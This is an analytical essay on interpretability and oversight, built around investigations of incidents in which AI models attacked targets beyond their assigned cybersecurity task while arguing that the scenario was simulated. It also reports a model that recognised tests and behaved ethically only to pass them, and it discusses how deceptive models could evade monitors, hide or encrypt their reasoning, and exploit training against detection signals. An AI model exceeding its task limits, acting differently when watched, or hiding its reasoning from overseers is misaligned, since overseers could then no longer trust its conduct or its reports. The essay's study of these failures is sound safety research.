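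These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but they are weak because the difference is only 3.4 percentage points and the autoencoder's output is sometimes false. The investigators also checked the model's answers to their questions and found a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430, or about 4%. They note that even these may be harmless, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and a paragraph saying that it was "building a justification" may only describe that text. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own.

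The tools found even less in the research model. Apart from one point in the run, they found no sign in its activations that it was hiding doubts about the simulation. Investigators found the rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210 answers to one question in which the model said that it would not attack a real target and then carried on. As a check, they looked at answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal. How useful this comparison is depends on how many such answers there were. If they were the other 15 answers to the same question, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing no signal even if it were equally common in both groups.

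Neither tool changed anyone's conclusions about the incidents. The replays and the contradictory answers had already cast doubt on the models' stated beliefs, and the activations added weak evidence for that doubt. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly surprising, because the explanation it had to withdraw was based on written reasoning.

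Internal evidence may still help. The investigators used these tools only to read activations, and made all their interventions on the text. They did not, for instance, overwrite the model's representation of whether its target was real to see whether the attack stopped. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on behaviour alone are not robust to a model that deceives its trainers. The incidents don't test that argument, because these models didn't hide what they did.

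### What earlier audits had missed

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, its auditors rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, according to the system card. In the 100 AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 running out of context may explain part of that difference, but probably not most of it. Both assessments can be right about the situations they covered, because Anthropic's auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

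In April 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has examined. Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The incidents don't refute this, because they involved other models and Anthropic found no sign in them of goals beyond the assigned task. But they show that an audit can miss severe conduct of a kind the auditors already know about, since milder forms of both the recklessness and the biased reasoning had appeared in earlier system cards.

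Even finding past misconduct in the records proved difficult. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. This search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

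That claim of absence covers a finite set of records, so it is far easier to support than one about everything a model might do. The new scan also found all four known incidents again, but this is a small test. If each incident was equally easy to find, a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four.

### Causes in training and the newer models

Neither investigation explains why Mythos 5 came to reason this way. Anthropic examined its training data and found examples of biased reasoning in the reinforcement learning runs. If training were rewarding these examples, one would expect them to become more common over time, but they did not. Adding more exercises meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement in later models, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.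 Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to training details.

The improvement is hard to interpret. In the 100 scenarios, Opus 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. These newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenarios were a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

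In 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still went beyond the limits of its assigned task, but they are uncertain evidence of what it would do to a target it took to be real.

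## Which standard each oversight task needs

Anthropic's investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, although its reasoning could have misled an overseer who relied on it. The distinction matters because someone who says that an agent is deceiving its overseer is claiming three things:

1. The agent represents something as true.
2. Its words or actions convey the opposite.
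3. It conveys the opposite because of the effect on what the overseer believes.

The second part doesn't require the agent to say anything. The warehouse robot gives the supervisor a false belief just by walking to the depot. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

If the first part is missing, the agent has made an error. The robot with the faulty camera has stored the side door's position as the depot's, so it isn't hiding where it is trying to go. If the third part is missing, the conduct is a fixed response. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives the example of a model trained always to say that the sky is green, regardless of what it expects its listeners to think. The post also doesn't count purely sycophantic models, which tell users what they want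 to hear, as strategically deceptive, because they would not change their conduct if the circumstances were different.

To check the third part in the warehouse, the supervisor would have to separate being there from finding out what the robot does:

| Situation | Robot that responds to the supervisor's presence | Robot that responds to what the supervisor will find out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor present and watching | Depot | Depot |
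| Supervisor present but asleep | Depot | Side door |
| Supervisor away, camera recording | Side door | Depot |
| Supervisor away, no camera | Side door | Side door |

The nine-node tree tests only whether the supervisor is present, so it describes the first robot. On this strict definition, that robot isn't deceiving anyone, though the supervisor would still want to stop it. Even the second robot might have learned to respond to cameras and open eyes without representing anyone's beliefs. We could test this further by letting it learn that the camera is recording but that nobody will watch the footage.

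### Why deception is hard to label

Dennett's intentional stance describes a system in terms of beliefs and intentions, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study algorithms. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that nobody yet knows how to translate between the two. In the easiest case, one internal variable corresponds to one intentional state. For example, some language models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so researchers can use that direction to tell when the model has decided to refuse.

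Deception may not work like this. It might consist of several simpler states, or the network might represent the same thing in more than one way. There might also be no variable to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves can "know" that one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the whole search rather than from any single fact about the algorithm. The post borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is.

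Engineers might be able to build a deception detector without knowing how beliefs relate to variables, by training a classifier on the activations of agents that were deceiving and agents that weren't. But they would need examples with reliable labels, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, it is unclear which label Mythos 5's run should get, even after hundreds of replays and questions.

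Models that researchers train to deceive are easier to label, but they may differ from models that learn to deceive on their own. According to Anthropic, detectors tested on these deliberately trained models and on artificial datasets have had discouraging results, and on one benchmark they failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires. These include predicting what other people will think, telling training from use, keeping a goal for a long time, and reasoning where overseers can't see it. Most are common enough to study without waiting for a model to scheme.

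*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, the tool Anthropic also used to investigate the incidents. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a true description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The findings support the first part of a deception claim, that the model represented something it did not say, but they don't show that it stayed silent in order to influence anyone.

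### Flagging an action and tracing an incident

Many oversight tasks don't require settling whether an agent is deceptive. To flag a suspicious action, an overseer needs only a signal that is more common when something is wrong. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, but reviewers can find 90 of the 100 harmful actions by checking about 10,000 actions instead of a million.

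In the warehouse, "it heads for the depot" would work well as the basis for a monitor even though it is a bad explanation. A program could compare each step with the depot route and flag any difference. This would catch the robot in all 50 unwatched states where the routes split, without any account of why it left the route. Timing would be a bigger problem, because a robot that comes along the southernmost row from the west does nothing unusual until the step that takes it out of the side door. The program would have to block that step, not just record it.

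Tracing the cause of a known incident takes more, because a signal that accompanies an action may play no part in causing it. Investigators need to show that changing one factor changes the agent's behavior and that changing the rival factors does not. Anthropic used this method to establish that Opus 4.7 had been wrong about its permission, not about whether the company was real. The explanation only has to hold for the incident and close variations on it. It doesn't have to identify any part of the network unless the developers want to repair that part.

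### Showing that a hidden goal exists

Suppose the robot is in the eighth column, the supervisor is watching, and the robot steps east. The supervisor puts it back in the same cell, leaves the lights on and walks out, and this time the robot steps west. The robot's policy is deterministic and nothing else has changed, so this one intervention shows that the robot's choice depends on whether the supervisor is there. With an agent that chooses partly at random, the supervisor would have to repeat the test to rule out chance.

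Watching the robot at work could never show the opposite. A robot with the errand and an honest robot take the same step in all 100 watched states, so for a watched log of any length:

P(log | errand) / P(log | no errand) = 1

If an agent with a hidden errand would be just as likely to take the watched steps as an agent without one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and watching those steps doesn't change the odds that the errand exists. A supervisor who thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden errand should still think so after watching a million such steps.

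The intervention also has to be well chosen. In the third column, the robot steps east whether or not the supervisor leaves, so the same test there would reveal nothing. An intervention that doesn't change the robot's action is therefore weak evidence that the robot ignores the supervisor.

Anthropic's researchers ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. It also reports that the model misbehaved about 8% of the time when the researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from its activations. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so 8% may not be the rate in ordinary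 use. But the result showed that the 0% was misleading, which more of the same tests might never have revealed.

Several goals and habits would make the robot track the supervisor, so the tracking alone does not establish its goal. The supervisor could tell some of them apart by locking the side door. Showing that the robot is deceiving anyone would also require the tests with the camera and the sleeping supervisor. Together these tests cover only a handful of situations, and they don't require an explanation of how the robot avoids shelves or manages its battery.

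### Predicting conduct under new conditions

If the agent stays the same and engineers can simulate the new conditions, they can run it and see what it does. They need an explanation when they can't build the simulation, or when they are about to change the agent, for example by training it further.

A compressed explanation is useful for predicting what the robot will do in new situations. If the owner extends the warehouse to 20 by 20 cells, the table of 200 actions has no rows for the new cells, but the rule "when the supervisor is absent, it heads for the side door" gives a prediction for all of them. That prediction might be wrong. If the network has memorised a step for each cell, the rule fits its past behaviour but doesn't describe how it works, so the rule can't be relied on in cells the robot has never seen. To trust the prediction, engineers would have to check that the network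 computes the direction to its target.

The Sokoban agent is an example of how knowing a mechanism helps. Researchers knew that its plans faded with distance, so they could predict that strengthening certain connections would help it on larger boards. They could not predict which of several boxes it would push next, because they hadn't explained how it chose among them.

### Ruling out deception anywhere

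One way to support a claim that an agent never deceives is to check its behaviour in every state, which requires no explanation of the network. That could work for the warehouse robot, but not for a language-model agent.

The other way is to go through the network instead of the states. Let X(p) mean that p, a part of the network or a group of parts, produces deceptive behaviour. The two kinds of claim are then:

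existence: X(p) for some p

absence: not X(p) for every p

An existence claim needs only one example, while an absence claim needs an account of every part and of how harmless-looking parts might combine. Even the 26 attention heads of the indirect-object circuit form about 67 million groups. Nobody could check each group separately, so researchers would have to explain how the whole network works and show that anything left unexplained could not produce deception in any state.

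The account could consist of separate explanations for different regions of the state space rather than a single rule, as long as the regions together covered every state. The fifteen short explanations of the warehouse robot's steps form such an account. But an explanation that holds for 99.9% of states would leave the overseer with the same problem in the remaining 0.1%.

The table sets out the least that each task seems to need.

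| Task | Prediction | Causal sufficiency | Compression | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a suspicious action | Better than chance, with a manageable number of false alarms | Not needed | Not needed | States the agent meets while monitored |
| Find the cause of an incident | Right about how replays will change | Not needed if changing the cause changes the conduct | Not needed | The incident and close variations |
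| Show that a hidden goal exists | Right in a few new situations where rival accounts disagree | Not needed, but interventions are | Helps in choosing between accounts | A few well-chosen states |
| Predict conduct under new conditions | Accurate in those conditions | Needed when nobody can run the agent in them | Needed when there are too many cases to list | The new conditions |
| Rule out deception anywhere | Right in every state | Needed unless someone can check every state | Needed if people are to check the account | The whole state space |

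Only the last task, ruling out deception, calls for something like a complete explanation. It also requires a stronger standard of causal sufficiency than the one used for circuits, because a circuit can produce a behaviour by itself while the rest of the network contains a second mechanism for something else. Researchers therefore have to show what the rest of the network can do as well as what the circuit does.

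### From single parts to whole models

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew a similar line in 2022, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. What he calls best-case transparency means choosing a part of a model and understanding it, and researchers can start with the easiest parts. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer whether a given thing exists anywhere in the model. He divides progress into eight levels, which fit into a grid:

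| What researchers can do | For chosen parts of a model | For anything in a model that isn't deceptive | For anything in a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the finished network | Level 1 | Level 4 | – |
| Understand how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Train against a tool's readings without making them wrong | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

The bottom row covers cases where developers act on a tool's findings. Suppose a tool indicates that a model's objective includes gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer detects this. The objective may no longer include coins, or it may still include them in a form the tool can't detect. In 2022, Hubinger knew of essentially no progress on this problem, even for single parts.

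Deceptive models have their own column because they would work against the tools. Hubinger uses "deceptive" for a model that understands its training and plays along with it to look aligned, which is narrower than lying. Such a model could work against the tools without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations. It could avoid thinking about deception very often, or resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and reconsider only then. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to beat a lie detector by thinking differently.

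Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also produce a network that evades a tool. But it works in small, simple steps that researchers might be able to follow, whereas a deceptive model could plan as well as a person or better. Hubinger therefore ranks level 7 harder than level 6. He has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model, because he suspects the only realistic way to detect one is to watch it develop and catch it planning to evade the tools.

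Tools at levels 4 and 5 give reliable answers only if the model isn't deceptive, so overseers can't use them to find out whether it is. A failed search for deception is therefore much less informative than a failed search for, say, knowledge of a fact the model has no reason to hide.

Hubinger suggests looking for a precursor, something a model must have before it can deceive and that is easier to detect than deception, such as planning far ahead. If developers could train a model to plan only a short way ahead, it might never become deceptive, and tools at level 6 would be enough. This works only if deception requires the precursor, and he warns that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave as if it planned further ahead.

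Deception seems to require several abilities that models already have, including recognising tests, inferring a good deal about their users and solving hard problems without writing down their reasoning. Developers therefore can't rule out deception by showing that a current model lacks these precursors. Lasting goals of the model's own are a better precursor to check for, but developers would have to show that such goals are absent from the whole model, and no existing tool can establish that.

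### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer networks. In notes to an interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that by mid-2025 Nanda hoped instead for tools that could pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods filling the gaps.

How useful such a tool would be depends on whether its misses are random. If they were, it would have about an 81% chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment, and it would almost certainly detect at least one occurrence of a thought that recurred ten times. If it always missed the same tenth of concepts, it would never detect a thought in that tenth, however often the thought recurred. The tool could be good at flagging actions in both cases, but in the second it could not support a claim that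 a thought was absent.

Nanda also doubts that interpretability will ever be a highly reliable way to show that a model isn't deceptive. A researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism can't easily tell whether none exists or the search missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. He thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, so he wants overseers to combine many imperfect methods.

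In December 2025, his team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic interpretability. It would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and kept reducing their error in reproducing a network's activity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. The team had also expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team considered the work on Sonnet 4.5 a better example to follow, because researchers there solved part of a practical problem with a very incomplete understanding of the network.

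Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand fully how networks work, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly. Another reason is that, after recent incidents, Anthropic had to explain publicly why its models had behaved as they did. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model's behaviour.

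These aims correspond closely to the first, second and fourth tasks in the table of standards, none of which requires a complete explanation. The change of priorities seems right for those tasks, but it leaves a gap because developers still need the fifth. Anthropic's statement that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals is a claim about the whole model, and better monitors and incident reports can support such a claim only indirectly.

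### The case for understanding everything

In December 2025, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A programmer who opens a proper debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most where competing hypotheses fit the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming.

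His other argument is that developers who suppress a bad behaviour without knowing why their method works can't tell when it will stop working. If they understood the mechanism, they would have a better chance of knowing which changes would break the method. This argument is strong for the fourth task, where the overseer has to predict what a changed agent will do.

Leo Gao also argues that researchers can measure the ambitious programme's progress. His team trained new language models in which most connections are absent, and found circuits that use about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The indirect-object circuit, which performs a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The small circuits also pass a harsher test, in which researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over ordinary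 text. An early version of the circuit for in-context learning had failed under that kind of replacement.

These circuits are impressive, but they have the same limitation as a decision tree distilled from a network. They explain models that researchers built to be easy to explain, and nobody has shown that they explain the models people use. Leo Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that his team could extend the method to existing models. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He sees this as plenty of room for the field to improve, but it is less encouraging for anyone who needs an absence claim soon.

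One critic of the post argued that people cannot fully understand a capable model, because it has absorbed much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. Even someone with unlimited time to answer a single question about the model would need all that detail to show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes their answer wrong. A good argument short of proof might be enough, but the critic had become less optimistic about that too, because networks contain backups and components that work against the main mechanism.

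This objection applies fully to claims that something is absent and much less to the other tasks. An investigator who has found a hidden goal by intervention doesn't have to worry that there is a second one elsewhere in the network. The critic accepted that ambitious research could produce useful tools and wanted it to continue alongside the rest.

ARC plans to give its explanations to an algorithm instead of a person, which would answer the objection about detail. But so far ARC cannot explain even a trained network with 432 parameters well enough to deduce the network's accuracy.

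### What the unexplained part could hide

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offered the ambitious side a new argument, that researchers gave up on reading neurons too early. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a modern model, Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

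Cammarata thinks most neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and adds that the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

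If Cammarata is right, some of Google DeepMind's pessimism was about the wrong tool. Its team had spent 2024 training sparse autoencoders to untangle networks that, on his account, had little to untangle. Researchers could instead study the networks' own neurons, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale.

The pragmatic side can reasonably reply by asking how small the unexplained part has to be, a question it came to ask about its own autoencoders. A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 neurons. If 2% of that model's neurons were unexplained, they would have room for about 45 circuits of that size. A small unexplained share is reassuring to someone looking for the cause of an incident, who will probably find it among the other 98%, but much less so to someone who has to rule out a hidden mechanism.

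Labeling every neuron also doesn't explain what the neurons do together. If deception lies in how a network's parts are organized, as a university lies in how its buildings are organized, researchers could label every neuron correctly and find none that stands for deceiving anyone. They would also have to understand the circuits, and Cammarata agrees that circuits are part of the work.

Another response to the problem of the remainder is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they have explained 99.9% of a model, they could build a copy from the explained parts and use it if it works well enough. Nobody would then have to prove that the unexplained 0.1% was harmless. Replacing the warehouse robot's network with a readable tree follows the same idea.

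Copying just the explained parts of an agent works only if those parts do exactly what their labels describe. A neuron labelled "supervisor present" might also carry other information in the exact strength of its activity, and a copy that preserved those strengths would preserve that information. To be sure of excluding it, engineers would have to rebuild each part from its description alone. Leo Gao proposes a similar test, in which researchers replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and check whether performance drops. The test would measure how much of the model the labels capture, and it could also produce a model that an overseer had better reason to trust.

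### Hiding from partial methods

The best argument against relying on partial methods is that using them may make them worse. Many of these methods give developers a signal of bad behaviour, which they then try to reduce. Training directly against the signal rewards a model for behaving better, but also for misbehaving in ways the signal misses. This is the problem in the bottom row of Hubinger's grid. One defender of ambitious research argued in reply to Leo Gao's post that deeper understanding should be less vulnerable to this, because developers could correct a problem at its source.

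Developers can slow the damage by keeping some signals out of training and using them only to choose between finished models, though this selection still favours models that happen to escape detection. Another commenter described the worst case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late. Full understanding might expose the encryption, but Hubinger's argument about deceptive models applies to ambitious tools as well as modest ones. Nobody has tested either kind of tool against a model trying to defeat it with comparable skill.

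The remaining dispute is mostly about how to spend limited time. A critic of Google DeepMind's change of research direction doubted that important discoveries come from work planned around its impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that several modest reductions in risk can add up to a large one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that ambitious methods might succeed with more time and investment, and doesn't call for work on them to stop.

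The defender of ambitious research thought such research could succeed in time if advanced AI was more than a few years away or if AI systems could do much of the work. The second condition looks more likely than it did in 2025. AI agents already recover most of the known findings about a Sokoban agent. However, they do worst at explaining its algorithm, and an absence claim would depend on that explanation.
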